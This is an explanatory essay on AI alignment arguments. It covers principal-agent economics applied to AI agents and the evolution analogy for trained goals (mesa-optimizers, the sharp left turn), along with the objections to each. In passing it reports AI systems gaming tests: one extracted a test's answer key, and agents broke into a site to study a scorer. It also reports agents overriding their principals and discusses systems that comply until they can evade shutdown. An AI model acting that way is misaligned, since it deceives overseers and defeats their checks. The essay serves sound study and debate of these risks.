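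Hanson's "infinitely smart" agents also seem less impressive because a perfectly rational agent in a model only picks the best option from a short list that an economist wrote. In the real world, a smarter agent is likely to have more options. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted the source code that contained a test's expected answer, an option that METR had not meant to give it. Hanson wrote that the literature "has not found that smarter agents are more problematic", but a commenter under Armstrong's post noted that this would also be true if nobody had ever modelled the question.

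Hardly any economists seem to have modelled a principal who is less rational than the agent. Carlier and Davidson found just two such papers after what they call extensive searching, including conversations with several contract theorists. The economist Takuro Yamashita told them that economists' questions usually require a limited agent instead. A typical study looks at how a sophisticated firm, as principal, exploits a customer's mistakes. Hanson said in an online discussion that models with limited principals do exist and show no huge added rents. When asked for examples, he linked to three papers, but the questioner reported that in all three either the agent was less rational or both parties were equally limited.

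Carlier and Davidson doubted that writing the missing models would teach us much about accidents. They argued that once we assume the principal has overlooked a catastrophic option, the catastrophe follows almost directly, and that we can't learn whether she will overlook one from a model of contracts. Hanson disagreed, replying that ordinary working relationships are full of things the principal hasn't thought of, and that if this caused a large share of real agency problems, economists would have had good reason to model it. He added that the supply and demand model is very useful even though its conclusions also follow directly from its assumptions.

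The reply to Hanson conceded that unawareness on this scale would break with experience, which counts against the Bostrom and Yudkowsky scenario, but held that a sudden and massive gap in intelligence would naturally produce it. So the disagreement is largely about whether such a gap will open, and how suddenly. The principal-agent literature can't settle that, because it is a question about the pace of AI progress.

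Carlier and Davidson also call the models brittle, because small changes in the assumptions can change the results. They quote a contract theory textbook, according to which there are very few general results about the best form of contract. They conclude that "How big are AI agency rents?" has no general answer, since so much depends on the task. Hanson objected that this complaint applies to any theory in any field, and that he had claimed only that his opponents carried the burden of argument. He has a point about brittleness, since it alone is a weak reason to ignore a literature. The complaint about overlooked options is much stronger because it identifies which assumption fails and how the result changes without it.

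### Does poor monitoring create rents?

Christiano and Hanson agreed that any wealth AI systems acquired for themselves would come from agency rents, so it matters where those rents come from. The original version of Carlier and Davidson's post said that agents "will" get some rents when interests diverge and monitoring is imperfect. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who often writes about AI safety, asked why, arguing that competing agents should bid their pay down until no rent was left. He had found a lecture with a model in which interests diverged and monitoring was imperfect, but the agent earned no rent.

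They changed "will" to "could" and thanked Dai in a footnote. But the explanation he got was that a principal who could monitor perfectly would punish any shirking and leave the agent no rent. This didn't give Dai the model he still wanted, in which imperfect monitoring creates a rent without help from some other advantage, such as a lack of competitors.

Dai was right that imperfect monitoring isn't enough to create a rent. In the bonus example, letting the principal fine the agent for failure removed the rent, even though she still couldn't see its effort. Carroll (2015), in *Robustness and Linear Contracts*, makes the same point more generally: a principal who can demand payment from the agent can in effect sell it the whole project. Here she would charge 70. The agent would work hard because it would keep all the proceeds, and it would expect a net gain of 80 − 10 − 70 = 0.

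However, competition would not remove this rent in the way Dai suggested. Suppose a rival offers to do the job for a bonus of 20. It would take it easy, because it would expect to gain 8 that way and only 6 from hard work. The principal would then keep 32 instead of 60, so she should turn the cheaper offer down. Rivals could compete the rent away by paying the principal for the job in advance, but only if they had money.

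The size of these rents is uncertain for AI. Carlier and Davidson expect them to grow if tasks become more complex and harder to monitor. But they also expect more competition, because copying an AI system is far easier than training another human worker, and in some settings a principal with many candidates could choose the one with the smallest incentive problem. It is also unclear what a rent would consist of. They suggest computing power that the system could use for its own purposes. They note that a system switched off after each task would have trouble saving anything.

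### Who enforces the contract?

Nearly all agency theory assumes that courts will enforce whatever contract the parties sign. Armstrong thought Hanson's argument failed because of this assumption, but Carlier and Davidson considered it one of the less serious problems. Enforcement seems plausible while AI systems are about as smart as people, or if people use powerful AI systems to enforce contracts with other AI systems. Carlier and Davidson argued that if enforcement failed, people would promptly notice and stop using AI.

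This is too optimistic, as a commenter argued. People can stop in time only if the failures start small, and a system that behaves well until it no longer has to won't fail in small ways first. People might also notice small failures and carry on because the losses were minor and the benefits large. Economists have studied contracts that enforce themselves because both sides want to keep dealing with each other. But Carlier and Davidson doubt that a system too powerful for the police or the army to control would gain much from working with people again.

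Another commenter thought Armstrong had taken the word "contract" too literally. People usually build software to do certain things rather than sign agreements with it, so the real contract is the system's own motivation, and nobody needs a court to make the system act on it. This would be a good answer if developers could choose the motivation directly.

### Pay and training

A bonus motivates an employee because she already wanted money before she met her employer, and economists can predict her choice by comparing what each option would bring her. A reward in training instead changes the network's weights, and so changes the agent itself.

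Alex Turner argued in 2022 that reward is not, in general, the optimization target of a system trained by reinforcement learning. In his example, a person presses a button whenever a robot puts trash in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever computations led the robot to put the trash there, and those were probably about trash and bins. Later the robot works out that the button causes these changes. Turner sees no reason for it to try to seize the button, since nothing in its training has strengthened a desire for button presses. It might even stay away from the button, because pressing it could turn it into a robot that no longer cared about trash.

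If this is right, the inequality in the bonus example, which compares the agent's gain from hard work with its gain from idleness, doesn't describe what a trained system does. The system need not want the reward or even know about it. Developers can change what an agent pursues without paying it, which employers can't do. But employers know roughly what an agent wants, while developers write the reward and only find out afterwards what motivation it produced, so they can't assume the two match. A manager whose pay stops will probably leave, whereas a deployed AI system usually gets no further reward and carries on with whatever its training instilled.

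Turner limited the argument to certain common training methods, and he accepted that some systems could come to value reward, as some people seem to value pleasure. In 2025 he added a correction. He had not understood in 2022 that a language model learns a great deal from text before reinforcement learning begins, so it may already have thoughts about reward that training can strengthen. He said that whether this happens is an empirical question. The agents that broke into Hugging Face to learn how a scorer worked are some evidence that it can, although an agent may study a scorer for reasons other than valuing a high score.

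The contrast with employment also matters less for customers than for developers. A company that buys access to a finished model gets an agent whose dispositions somebody else has already formed, which is much closer to hiring. *Of Models and Tin-Men*, a 2023 paper by Phelps and Ranson, gave agents built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a simple online shopping task, and both overrode their principal's objectives. GPT-3.5 responded in a more nuanced way to changes in who knew what, while GPT-4 stuck more rigidly to its earlier training. In a comment under Hanson's post, one of the two researchers argued for studying such conflicts directly. Economists would recognise the customer's position, although the experiment can't tell us much about far more capable systems.

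### A guarantee that needs a floor

Some work in economics does consider options the principal doesn't know about. Carroll studies a principal who knows some of the things an agent can do and suspects there are others. The principal has no idea how likely these are, so she judges each contract by the worst result it could bring her. Carroll proves that the best contract under this test is linear, meaning the agent gets a fixed share of the output.

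Suppose the principal knows of one action, which produces 1,800 on average and costs the agent 200. She offers the agent a third of the output. The known action would then earn the agent an average of 600 − 200 = 400, so it will choose an unknown action only if that brings it at least as much. Its pay will therefore average at least 400. Since she keeps twice what she pays, she is sure of at least 800 on average, whatever the agent does. Her guarantee would be 700 with a half share and 750 with a quarter, and Carroll's formula gives a third as the best share overall.

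This looks like exactly what developers need, a way to delegate safely to a system with unknown abilities. But in Carroll's basic model the worst possible output is zero, so an unknown action may waste the principal's money but can't leave her with a large loss. The floor can be lower, as long as she knows where it is, and the agent then gets a share of everything above it. If the worst outcome is a loss of L, Carroll's formula gives her a guarantee of

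2,000 − 2√(200 × (1,800 + L))

This is 800 when L is zero, and zero when L is 3,200. When L is 18,200, a share of output is still the best contract of its kind, but it only guarantees that she won't lose more than 2,000 on average, so she would be safer hiring nobody.

The loss also has to show up in the recorded output. In the extended bonus example, the damage is recorded as success, so paying the agent a share of the recorded output would reward the damage. Carroll says the model doesn't suit cases where the agent could benefit greatly from undesirable actions, such as stealing everything it produces. The UK's AI Security Institute lists delegation under a threat of sabotage as an open problem in *Economic Theory and Game Theory*. Later work has strengthened the result in other ways. *Randomization and the Robustness of Linear Contracts* (Kambhampati, Peng and colleagues, 2025) shows that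 a principal can improve her guarantee, sometimes enormously, by choosing the agent's share at random.

### What is left of the comparison

The basic structure of the principal-agent problem carries over well to AI. Someone delegates a task to a system that may pursue something else, and checking its work takes time and effort. Rauba and colleagues need only this structure to argue that hidden information and hidden action call for different remedies. Their argument doesn't depend on whether the system wants money or how it came to want anything. Some practical advice also applies, and the extended example adds to it. A principal who doesn't know everything her agent can do should be wary of strong incentives, because they also reward actions she has overlooked.

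The size of the losses that human agents cause doesn't show how large the losses from AI agents would be. Hanson inferred from modest losses among people that AI agents would probably cause modest losses too. This uses the analogy as evidence, which requires the relevant conditions to be alike, and the models he relied on assume known options and enforceable contracts. But rejecting his argument doesn't make catastrophe likely. Those who expect one still have to show that AI systems will acquire conflicting goals and find dangerous options that people have overlooked, and calling the situation a principal-agent problem doesn't establish either claim.

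Carlier and Davidson still thought it worth building new models of the rents that AI agents could earn. Hanson had also told them to look for past situations that were strange in similar ways, and they proposed military security. Guards and protectors have killed national leaders and kings, and any bodyguard strong enough to be useful is strong enough to kill the ruler. They thought such cases were closer to many AI scenarios than the usual economic model, and wanted to know what made betrayal more likely and how rulers had guarded against it.

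## Evolution and inclusive fitness: the argument about trained goals

Anyone who expects AI systems to work against their developers has to explain where the conflicting goals would come from. One well-known explanation draws on evolutionary biology. Natural selection favoured our ancestors only for their success at passing on genes, but it produced humans who want many other things.

### Hamilton's rule

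Worker bees puzzled Darwin because they leave reproduction to their mother. If selection favours whatever leaves the most offspring, a tendency to give up offspring for the sake of others should disappear. In 1964 W. D. Hamilton worked out when it can spread instead. His condition, which biologists call Hamilton's rule, is

rb > c

where c is the number of offspring the helper gives up, b is the number of extra offspring the relative has as a result, and r is how closely the two are related. For full siblings r is ½. This doesn't measure overall genetic similarity, since people share most of their genes even with chimpanzees. It means that if you carry a rare gene variant, there is a 50% chance that your sister inherited it too.

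Suppose a bird gives up two chicks of her own to help her full sister, who then raises five more than she could have alone. Half of five is 2.5, which is more than 2, so the tendency to help will spread. Inclusive fitness combines the loss and the gain in one number, leaving out chicks the sister would have raised anyway, so helping raises the bird's inclusive fitness by half a chick. The tendency would not spread if the sister raised only three more (½ × 3 = 1.5), or if the birds were half-sisters (¼ × 5 = 1.25).

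Birds don't do this calculation, but a bird that helps whichever birds it grew up with will follow Hamilton's rule well enough, as long as those birds are usually its siblings. If an unrelated bird's egg ends up in the nest, it will help the chick that hatches too. The rule describes which tendencies spread, but not what happens in the bird's head.

### Carrying out adaptations

Anthropologists disagreed about whether the same is true of people. In the late 1970s and the 1980s, one school expected people to behave in whatever way would maximise their inclusive fitness. The anthropologist Donald Symons, a leading critic of this view, argues in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation* (1990) that researchers should study adaptations, the tiny fraction of an organism's features that selection shaped for a particular function. He treats this as a separate question from whether a person's behaviour today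 increases her number of descendants.

The psychologist Leda Cosmides and the anthropologist John Tooby joined Symons at the University of California, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Psychology* traces the modern field to that period. Tooby and Cosmides (1992), in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture*, put the point in the form that AI researchers later picked up, writing that individual organisms are "best thought of as adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers". Selection preserves mechanisms that worked often enough in the past, but it can't adjust one organism's behaviour to suit a particular situation. For example, a hedgehog that rolls into a ball in front of a car is using a defence that worked against predators.

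The LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors* applies this to food. If our taste buds maximised fitness, someone eating too many calories and too few vitamins would start to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers disgusting. That doesn't happen, because taste buds carry out an adaptation to conditions in which calories were scarce.

Writers on AI mostly use two examples, artificial sweeteners and contraception. Sweetness once led people to calories, but sucralose tastes sweet and supplies none, which is why people buy it. Contraception is the more striking example because it directly affects reproduction. Sexual desire led to children reliably enough that humans did not need to evolve a separate check on whether a given act could produce any. People who use contraception satisfy the desire while preventing the outcome that caused it to evolve.

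### One argument in three strengths

The argument about AI comes in a weak, a middle and a strong form, and each builds on the one before:

1. Natural selection favoured only inclusive fitness, and it produced human beings.
2. Human beings mostly pursue other things, such as food, sex and love, and they will sacrifice inclusive fitness to get them.
3. So a process that selects for one thing can produce a capable system that pursues others. *This is the weak form.*
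4. Current training resembles natural selection in the respects that caused this. It scores what a system does, and systems with quite different goals can earn the same score.
5. So current training will probably produce systems that pursue something other than what it rewarded. *This is the middle form.*
6. As a system becomes more capable, it gains options that it never had in training, and nothing corrects its goals at the same rate.
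7. So the gap between what the system does and what its training rewarded will widen sharply. *This is the strong form.*

The weak form of the argument needs only the first two premises, because one real case is enough to support it. The fourth and sixth premises are claims about machine learning, which biological evidence cannot establish. Critics dispute both, and some also dispute the second, pointing out how numerous humans have become.

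The second premise is also about what people pursue, so it goes beyond the claim that they execute adaptations. When a hedgehog curls up on a road, an old mechanism is misfiring. Someone who plans ahead and buys contraceptives is using intelligence to pursue a goal that selection did not favour for its own sake, and people who worry about advanced AI are worried about that kind of competence.

### Two essays about people

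Yudkowsky took up the biologists' point in November 2007, in two essays now on the site Read the Sequences. *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers* compares a taste bud to a Phillips-head screwdriver. The screwdriver's designer meant it to turn screws, but it won't reshape itself to fit a flat-head screw, because the purpose was in the designer's mind and not in the tool. A taste bud likewise contains no record of what it was good for. Today it may lead someone to eat chocolate, gain weight, get fewer dates and have fewer children, the opposite of its effect on the ancestors in whom it evolved. Yudkowsky used these ideas to explain people and drew no conclusion about machines.

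*Thou Art Godshatter* asks why selection didn't produce creatures that simply wanted inclusive fitness. The essay argues that such creatures are possible in principle. One that knew it had to eat in order to reproduce would eat without needing to feel hungry. But people have had the concept of natural selection for less than two centuries, and a creature that tried to maximise its fitness without detailed knowledge of biology would do badly.

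Brains learned from immediate rewards long before any animal could reason about distant consequences. An animal ate sugary fruit in autumn because it tasted good, and couldn't work out that the fruit would become fat that helped it survive the winter and mate in spring. In Yudkowsky's phrase, the single criterion of inclusive fitness had "splintered into a thousand shards of desire". When our ancestors began to reason, they reasoned about how to get the things they already found rewarding, which was a much smaller change than rebuilding their motivation around a new goal.

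Yudkowsky blames this mainly on evolution being stupid. A human engineer, he writes, would have foreseen the problem and written the goal in directly, with no risk of the creature inventing condoms. On its own, that is fairly encouraging about AI, but the comparison became a warning because developers of neural networks can't write the goal in directly either. Their position is closer to natural selection's than to the engineer's.

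### Brains as learned optimizers

In "Risks from Learned Optimization", Hubinger and colleagues introduced technical terms for the comparison. They call the training algorithm a base optimizer, and if it produces a network that itself searches for good actions, they call that network a mesa-optimizer. Their example is evolution as the base optimizer and human brains as the mesa-optimizers. They wanted to replace an older term, "optimization daemons", which also came from discussions about humans and evolution, because it made the systems sound too much like people.

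They also used evolution to illustrate why training might produce a system that searches at all. A plant runs on fixed responses that selection tuned directly, whereas an animal with a brain can work out what to do in a situation none of its ancestors met. They measure optimisation in bits, with one bit for each halving of the set of possible answers. Suppose the base optimizer has P bits to spend on N kinds of situation, and each kind needs a completely different response. It can spend f(x) of them on building a system that does x bits of searching for itself, and divide the rest among ready-made responses. The total applied to each situation is then

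(P − f(x)) / N + x

For example, suppose P is 1,000 and each bit of searching ability takes 50 bits to build. Putting everything into ready-made responses gives 100 bits per situation if there are ten kinds of situation, but only 10 if there are a hundred. Putting everything into search gives 20 in both cases, because the system can direct all of its searching at whatever situation it is in. With these numbers, search is better once there are more than 50 kinds of situation. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model that makes many questionable assumptions, but it gives a reason to expect brains in a varied world, and perhaps something like them in networks trained on varied tasks.

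Hubinger and colleagues also use evolution to explain why a system that searches might end up pursuing proxies. They imagine a child who cares only about spreading her genes. To learn not to stub her toe, she would have to realise that stubbing it slightly lowers her chances of reproducing twenty years later. A child born disliking pain has a much easier task, because selection has already given her a reason to avoid injury and she only has to learn how. They expect a similar pressure towards proxies in complex training environments.

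They also describe a difference that weakens the comparison. Early humans had no way to learn about DNA from what they saw and heard, so caring about genes would have required an inborn model of genetics. Selection would also have had to fit that model into the genome, which specifies the brain only indirectly. Hunger and pain are far easier to specify because they relate directly to what we sense. Training, by contrast, sets a network's weights directly, and an AI system may find plenty of information about its intended goal in its data.

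The paper thus asserts the weak form outright and the middle form with conditions. If a network searches, and its training data can't distinguish the intended goal from many others, the network will most likely have one of the others. The paper doesn't assert the strong form, and it leaves open whether advanced systems would be dangerous in this way. Hubinger and colleagues thought a system might first become competent at pursuing proxies and possibly become better aligned later. Their main fear about capable systems was that one might learn what its training rewarded and comply only as long as it had to. They used evolution again here, since people also studied the world around them and discovered the process that produced them.

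### The sharp left turn

*A central AI alignment problem* (2022), by Nate Soares of MIRI, makes much stronger claims. Soares expects that some AI system will eventually become good at physics, bioengineering and psychology without much training on its most impressive feats. He calls this the "sharp left turn" and predicts that the system will not keep behaving well after it. His "central analogy" is that selecting apes for inclusive fitness did not make the resulting humans think in terms of inclusive fitness.

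In his version, the mismatch between motives and fitness becomes visible only once humans can reason about genes. The apes ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good. They couldn't have done either for the sake of their genes, since they couldn't reason about genes, but to an observer they would have appeared to pursue fitness. Humans can reason about genes, so they could in principle have started eating and having sex for the sake of their genes, but they invented condoms instead. If AI systems are like this, good behaviour in a less capable system is weak evidence of how a more capable one will behave.

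Soares also uses evolution to argue that the change will be sudden. Some people expect a state to have a slightly weaker AI before any small team has one that can threaten the world, and to keep it in check. He replies that natural selection is our one real example of intelligence being developed, and that it produced a species which, with its machines, sharply outperforms every other animal in airspeed, altitude and cargo capacity. Here he uses evolution as evidence, with a sample of one. He lists several objections he has heard, such as that humans owe their lead to culture or that natural selection wasn't optimising very intelligently, and says he won't argue the point further there.

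The strong form rests on a mechanism as well as the analogy. Soares argues that many different kinds of training all teach a system to think accurately and plan well, because the same methods work nearly everywhere. He compares this to sliding into a well. A system in the well is good at achieving its goals, whatever they are, and no similar force pulls those goals towards the ones its developers prefer. Once it is good at planning, it also has reasons to get round any restraints they trained into it, since almost any goal is easier to achieve if nobody can switch the system off. *Sharp Left Turn*, a later review of the post, complains that readers keep missing these dynamics and take Soares to be merely observing that abilities generalise further than alignment.

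The mechanism would need evidence from machine learning, and Soares says the post summarises his position more than it argues for it. He also says that some encouraging results wouldn't change his mind, such as language models answering moral questions well. Chimpanzees follow human cues more easily than squirrels do, but he argues that this doesn't make a chimpanzee with enhanced intelligence any more likely to give up hunger and eat purely for the sake of its genes. He admits it is inconvenient that people who doubt his view now may well keep doubting it until it is too late, because most of the warning evidence he expects has already appeared.

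### The book

Yudkowsky and Soares brought the argument to general readers in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Its fourth chapter, "You Don't Get What You Train For", uses evolution as a cautionary tale. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* explains that the chapter answers the natural thought that repeatedly selecting AI systems for friendly responses will give us friendly AI systems.

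The examples are mostly about food. According to SuperSummary's study guide to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an organism selected to like energy-rich food should love bear fat with honey and salt. People often prefer frozen ice cream, which has fewer calories, and some choose sucralose, which has none. The comparison is about predictability as well as divergence, since someone who knew everything about the ancestral diet would still have had trouble predicting ice cream. Robin Hanson, the economist who had objected to Christiano's scenario, paraphrases the book's core claim in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025) as saying that you can't predict much about what a mind will want in other circumstances from how it was selected or trained. His summary adds the peacock's tail as another surprising result of selection.

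*A lot of people want kids*, an article on the book's website, responds to the obvious objection that plenty of people want children. It points out that sperm banks have to pay donors, that people compete much harder for places at Ivy League universities than to donate sperm, and that most tyrants didn't even try to have thousands of children. The article then imagines a treatment that replaces all the DNA in a child's cells with other machinery, making the child immune to every illness without changing their personality. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that parents almost everywhere would eventually accept it, which would show that they love their children and don't care about genes as such.

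The thought experiment separates two things that have always gone together, much as moving the coin did in CoinRun. But no parent has ever faced the choice it describes, so it mainly illustrates what Yudkowsky and Soares already believe. They use it to answer the hope that AI systems might care about us at least a little. They think a system that cared about friendliness the way people care about genetic fitness would invent something that is to friendliness what birth control is to reproduction.

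This is the strong form again, with technology widening the gap. Soares explained it on the podcast Clearer Thinking with Oreos and Doritos. A taste for sugar and fat led our ancestors to eat healthily, but the small difference between what they liked and what was good for them became a big one when people could manufacture food. This version assumes less than the 2022 post, since a system only has to gain new options, not change how it thinks. It also predicts less about timing. Technology took thousands of years to separate appetite from fitness, and the example of fast food gives no reason to expect that an AI system's behaviour would fail all at once.

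### What corresponds to what

| In evolution | In machine learning |
|---|---|
| Natural selection | The training algorithm |
| Inclusive fitness | The reward |
| The genome, or the brain | The model's weights |
| The ancestral environment | The training data and environments |
| Hunger, sexual desire, love of children | Whatever goals the system has learned |
| Modern life | Deployment |
| Contraceptives and sweeteners | Options that were absent from training |

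The third row is the least settled. Weights are like a genome in that the outer process changes them directly, and like a brain in that they produce the behaviour. In humans, the genome and the brain are separate. Selection changes genomes, each genome builds a brain, and the brain then learns for decades without further selection. *Scheming AIs* (2023) suggests that the comparison would be closer if evolution had selected whole brains that already had the concepts needed to represent inclusive fitness as a goal.

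*Scheming AIs* also uses the comparison to ask what more training would do. If human technology stopped advancing and selection continued to act on people for a vastly longer time, they might come to value inclusive fitness for its own sake, or something very close to it, such as having as many children as possible. They might also pursue fitness as a way to gain power for some other long-term goal, much as an AI system might behave well in training for its own reasons. The paper calls this a loose analogy to prompt intuition. It is useful because the usual examples involve contraceptives, which were absent while selection was shaping human goals.

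Modern life is also an imperfect match for deployment. Selection still acts on us, but too slowly to have adjusted our appetites to cheap chocolate, whereas a deployed model's weights usually don't change until its developers train it again. Evolution also has no intentions, so fitness corresponds to the reward, but nothing on the left of the table corresponds to what the developers intended. The comparison is therefore relevant to inner misalignment but doesn't help us judge whether the reward was a good one.

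Unlike evolution, developers have intentions, and they can watch how a system turns out and change its training. The online *Resources for Chapter 4* list the differences between natural selection and gradient descent, the usual training algorithm, among the book's subjects. A reply to the book, *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient*, argues that training a model for a particular task is more like breeding animals for a trait than like selection in the wild.

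*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) makes a different argument from evolution, which does not depend on this mapping. It is about selection among AI systems. If systems vary, pass on their features and spread at different rates, the features that help them spread will become more common, whatever the systems were trained to do. In this argument, evolution literally causes the outcome. The paper presents this as an advantage over arguments from flaws in training, which it describes as depending on fragile mechanisms.

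### The listener as the example

A listener needs only ordinary experience, such as having enjoyed a dessert, to follow the argument from evolution, whereas to follow the CoinRun experiment she has to know roughly what an agent, a reward and a training level are. She can check the second premise of the evolution argument by asking herself whether she has ever chosen a meal for the sake of her genes. In a 2007 essay, Yudkowsky imagines people learning about inclusive fitness and responding, "Where's the fun in that?"

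The listener's own case also answers the common objection that a really intelligent machine would understand what its developers meant. She understands what natural selection favoured, perhaps in some detail, but knowing this doesn't make her want it. Soares observes that clever people are eager to make their beliefs more accurate but not to replace their pleasures with calculations about fitness. This is a quicker way to explain the difference between knowing a goal and having it than any definition of inner misalignment. It doesn't show that an AI system will be in the same position, because developers can reward a system for doing what they meant, whereas selection could never reward our ancestors for caring about a concept they didn't have.

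In a warning about AI, the listener would expect to identify with the people whose machine goes wrong, but in this example she is the product that went wrong, and she doesn't mind. In 2007 Yudkowsky thought the splintering of our desires had turned out well, though he noted that he was a human saying so. To appreciate the later argument, she has to switch roles and imagine that people are the ones whose goal got lost and that some other kind of mind is glad it did.

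## Objections to the evolution analogy, and the replies

Critics have challenged almost every step of the argument from evolution. Some dispute the biology, and others think that training a network differs too much from natural selection for the biology to matter. A few argue that machines are safe because they never evolved. Hardly any reject the weak form of the argument, which says only that a process that selects for one thing can produce a capable system that pursues other things. They mostly object to the middle form, that current training will probably produce such a system, and to the strong form, that the gap between what training selects for and what systems pursue will widen sharply as they become more capable.

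### Is fitness the target or the measurement?

The argument's first premise is that natural selection favoured only inclusive fitness. One objection is that this mistakes a measurement for a target. Suppose a breeder wants pale moths, and a single gene with a pale and a dark variant controls their colour. Of her 100 moths, 36 have two pale copies, 48 have one of each and 16 have two dark copies. She breeds all the moths with two pale copies, three-quarters of those with one of each and half of those with two dark copies. Each of these 80 moths passes on 100 copies of the gene. The 120 original pale copies become 5,400, or 45 each, and the 80 original dark copies become 2,600, or 32.5 each.

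Those two numbers are the fitnesses of the variants. But the breeder was selecting for colour, and the numbers only measure how strongly she favoured it. If she had preferred dark moths, the dark variant would have had the higher fitness. The same is true when birds do the selecting. After soot blackened English cities, birds found pale moths more easily, and dark ones took over. The pale ones returned when the air cleared. So selection favours particular traits for as long as they help, and has no constant goal called fitness that a species could abandon.

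Evolution selected our ancestors for traits that included sexual desire, jealousy and love of children, and we still have them all. Contraception also looks like less of a break with the past, because people have always had ways to limit their families, including the neglect and killing of infants. In one 2022 poll, 78% of people had children or wanted them. On this objection, if evolution is any guide, a system that developers train throughout for a single trait should keep that trait as it becomes more capable.

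According to the most detailed reply, the points about fitness are nearly all correct but don't matter. Some drives, such as the one that makes us blink, are little more than fixed behaviours. Others, such as curiosity, altruism and the fear of death, can be satisfied in so many ways that people have to work out how by reasoning. When circumstances change, an old drive like altruism can suddenly produce new behaviour. For nearly all of history no one could eradicate a disease. Then, within a few generations, people with the same drives but new means of acting on them wiped out smallpox. Someone who had watched only the earlier behaviour would not have predicted this, whether or not selection had a single constant target.

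Critics answer that ancient people would have understood and supported the campaign against smallpox. They argue that if AI systems carried their trained motives into new circumstances as faithfully, we would generally be pleased with the result. The smallpox example is fair, but a motive can stay recognisable while its effects on others change completely. A Stone Age hunter would understand the appetite behind a modern chicken farm, but the farm still harms the chickens.

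The objection weakens the strong form, because much of human motivation has survived an enormous increase in ability. It doesn't refute the weak form, since traits that spread because they helped our ancestors reproduce now often lead people to do things unrelated to reproduction.

A narrower objection is to the book's imagined treatment that replaces a child's DNA. Yudkowsky and Soares use it to argue that parents don't care about genes as such. But natural selection acts on inherited traits, and DNA is only the material that happens to carry them. If selection favoured copies of the molecule itself, our cells would be full of spare genomes, which take very few resources to make. Instead, human red blood cells discard their nuclei. If the replacement for DNA also passed the family's traits on to the grandchildren, the parents would lose nothing that selection favours.

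The reply is that the history of life can't show whether evolution selected for passing on traits or passing on DNA, because the two have always gone together, like the coin and the right-hand end of the level in CoinRun. The thought experiment is therefore a poor measure of how far people have strayed from what evolution selected for. It is also a good example of the problem the analogy is about, since a training history can fit several goals that only later lead to different behavior.

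### Does the size of the population count as success?

Some critics conclude that evolution is a case of successful alignment, because brains became vastly more powerful and the species flourished. There are more than eight billion people, and Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, put humans and their livestock at more than 96% of the total weight of mammals. These critics think it is a mistake to look for failures in individuals, because selection works by trying out many imperfect variants. Also, nobody could have aimed at inclusive fitness before Hamilton described it in 1964.

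However, selection doesn't favour large populations as such. Suppose one bush in a thicket grows a trunk. It shades its neighbours and takes their water, so its descendants spread. Once every plant is a tree, they all shade one another and put so much energy into their trunks that they bear less fruit than the bushes did. Selection has worked as usual, yet the average plant now leaves fewer offspring. The number of people alive is therefore weak evidence about whether people pursue what selection favoured.

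For individuals, though, the shortfall is large. A few men have fathered hundreds of children through sperm banks with little effort or expense, and nearly every other man who could do this doesn't. The usual objection is that selection never had a chance to favour using sperm banks, because our ancestors didn't have them. That is true, but a new option appeared and the old drives didn't lead people to take it, which is the same mechanism that worries people about AI.

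The objection is more useful as a question about how much a mismatch matters. People have pursued food, status and love for their own sakes, and for a long time this led them to have many descendants. A developer might be content with an AI system whose goals were as good a substitute for hers as ours have been for fitness. Whether she should be depends on what those goals are and how much power the system has to change its surroundings. Some defenders of the strong form reply that people may one day copy their minds into computers and stop using DNA, but that is a prediction, so it can't count as evidence from evolution.

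### Genomes, brains and weights

The usual analogy compares natural selection shaping a brain to a training algorithm shaping a system that plays Pac-Man, an example from *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*. Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, objects that this leaves out most of what shapes a brain. He argues that a genome supplies only a way of learning and some innate rewards, and that the learning that follows more closely resembles the training of a network.

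| | Natural selection | Learning within a lifetime | Training a network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | The genome | Connections in the brain | The weights |
| What guides the change | Reproduction | Innate rewards and failed predictions | A reward, or errors in prediction |
| How often it changes | Once a generation | Twice a second, on Pope's cautious estimate | After each batch of data |
| What remains afterwards | Genes | Whatever people teach to others | The weights |

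The evolution argument treats the ancestral environment as training and modern life as deployment. Pope objects that nobody alive today was trained in that environment, because each person is a fresh training run. A child who loves ice cream has eaten it, found it rewarding and learned to want more. On this account, she differs from her ancestors as we would expect of two systems trained on different data, which is not evidence that one trained system will behave strangely when its circumstances change. The objection applies to the middle form of the argument, which depends on a close resemblance between selection and training.

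The reply is that the mismatch still exists, but in a different place. The child finds ice cream rewarding because sweetness and fat once led people to useful food, and no amount of learning in her lifetime will adapt that innate reward to a world of supermarkets. If innate rewards correspond to the reward that developers write, we can ask whether brains end up wanting what those rewards evolved to promote.

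One thought experiment replaces natural selection with a competent designer. She wants people to have many descendants, so she gives them a brain that learns, makes injuries hurt and makes sugar taste good. She tests her design on the savannah, corrects a few mistakes and goes away for 100,000 years. When she returns, people are exploring imaginary worlds in video games and drinking sweetened water. Some of them dislike the appetite she gave them and take drugs to suppress it. She would have struggled to predict any of this, even though she made no foolish mistakes.

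This version of the comparison keeps much of the middle form without relying on natural selection. It also shows that the key assumption is the designer's absence. If she had come back every ten years, she could have adjusted the rewards before the sweetened water became popular. The story is therefore a warning about systems that people leave to act and invent things on their own for a long time. Pope agrees that learning within a lifetime is the more informative comparison, but adds that this is a very low bar.

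### Why human ability took off

The strong form also draws on how quickly humans overtook every other animal. Pope attributes this speed to culture. An animal may learn a great deal, but nearly all of it is lost when the animal dies, and the next generation starts again with slightly different genes. At two updates a second, a human brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in 20 years, while natural selection makes one. Even if only one part in 10,000 of what each generation learns reached the next, culture would gather information about 100,000 times as fast as genes do.

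On this account, brains improved fairly smoothly, and the sudden change came when they could pass on enough of what they learned. Before culture, almost all of that learning was lost. Pope sees no comparable loss in AI development. To recreate it, a developer would have to build one learning process inside another, give the inner one about a billion times more computing than the outer one, and leave it unsupervised. One well-known method that nests learning in this way used 10 to 40 times more computing on the inner process, and later work got similar results after removing almost all of that process.

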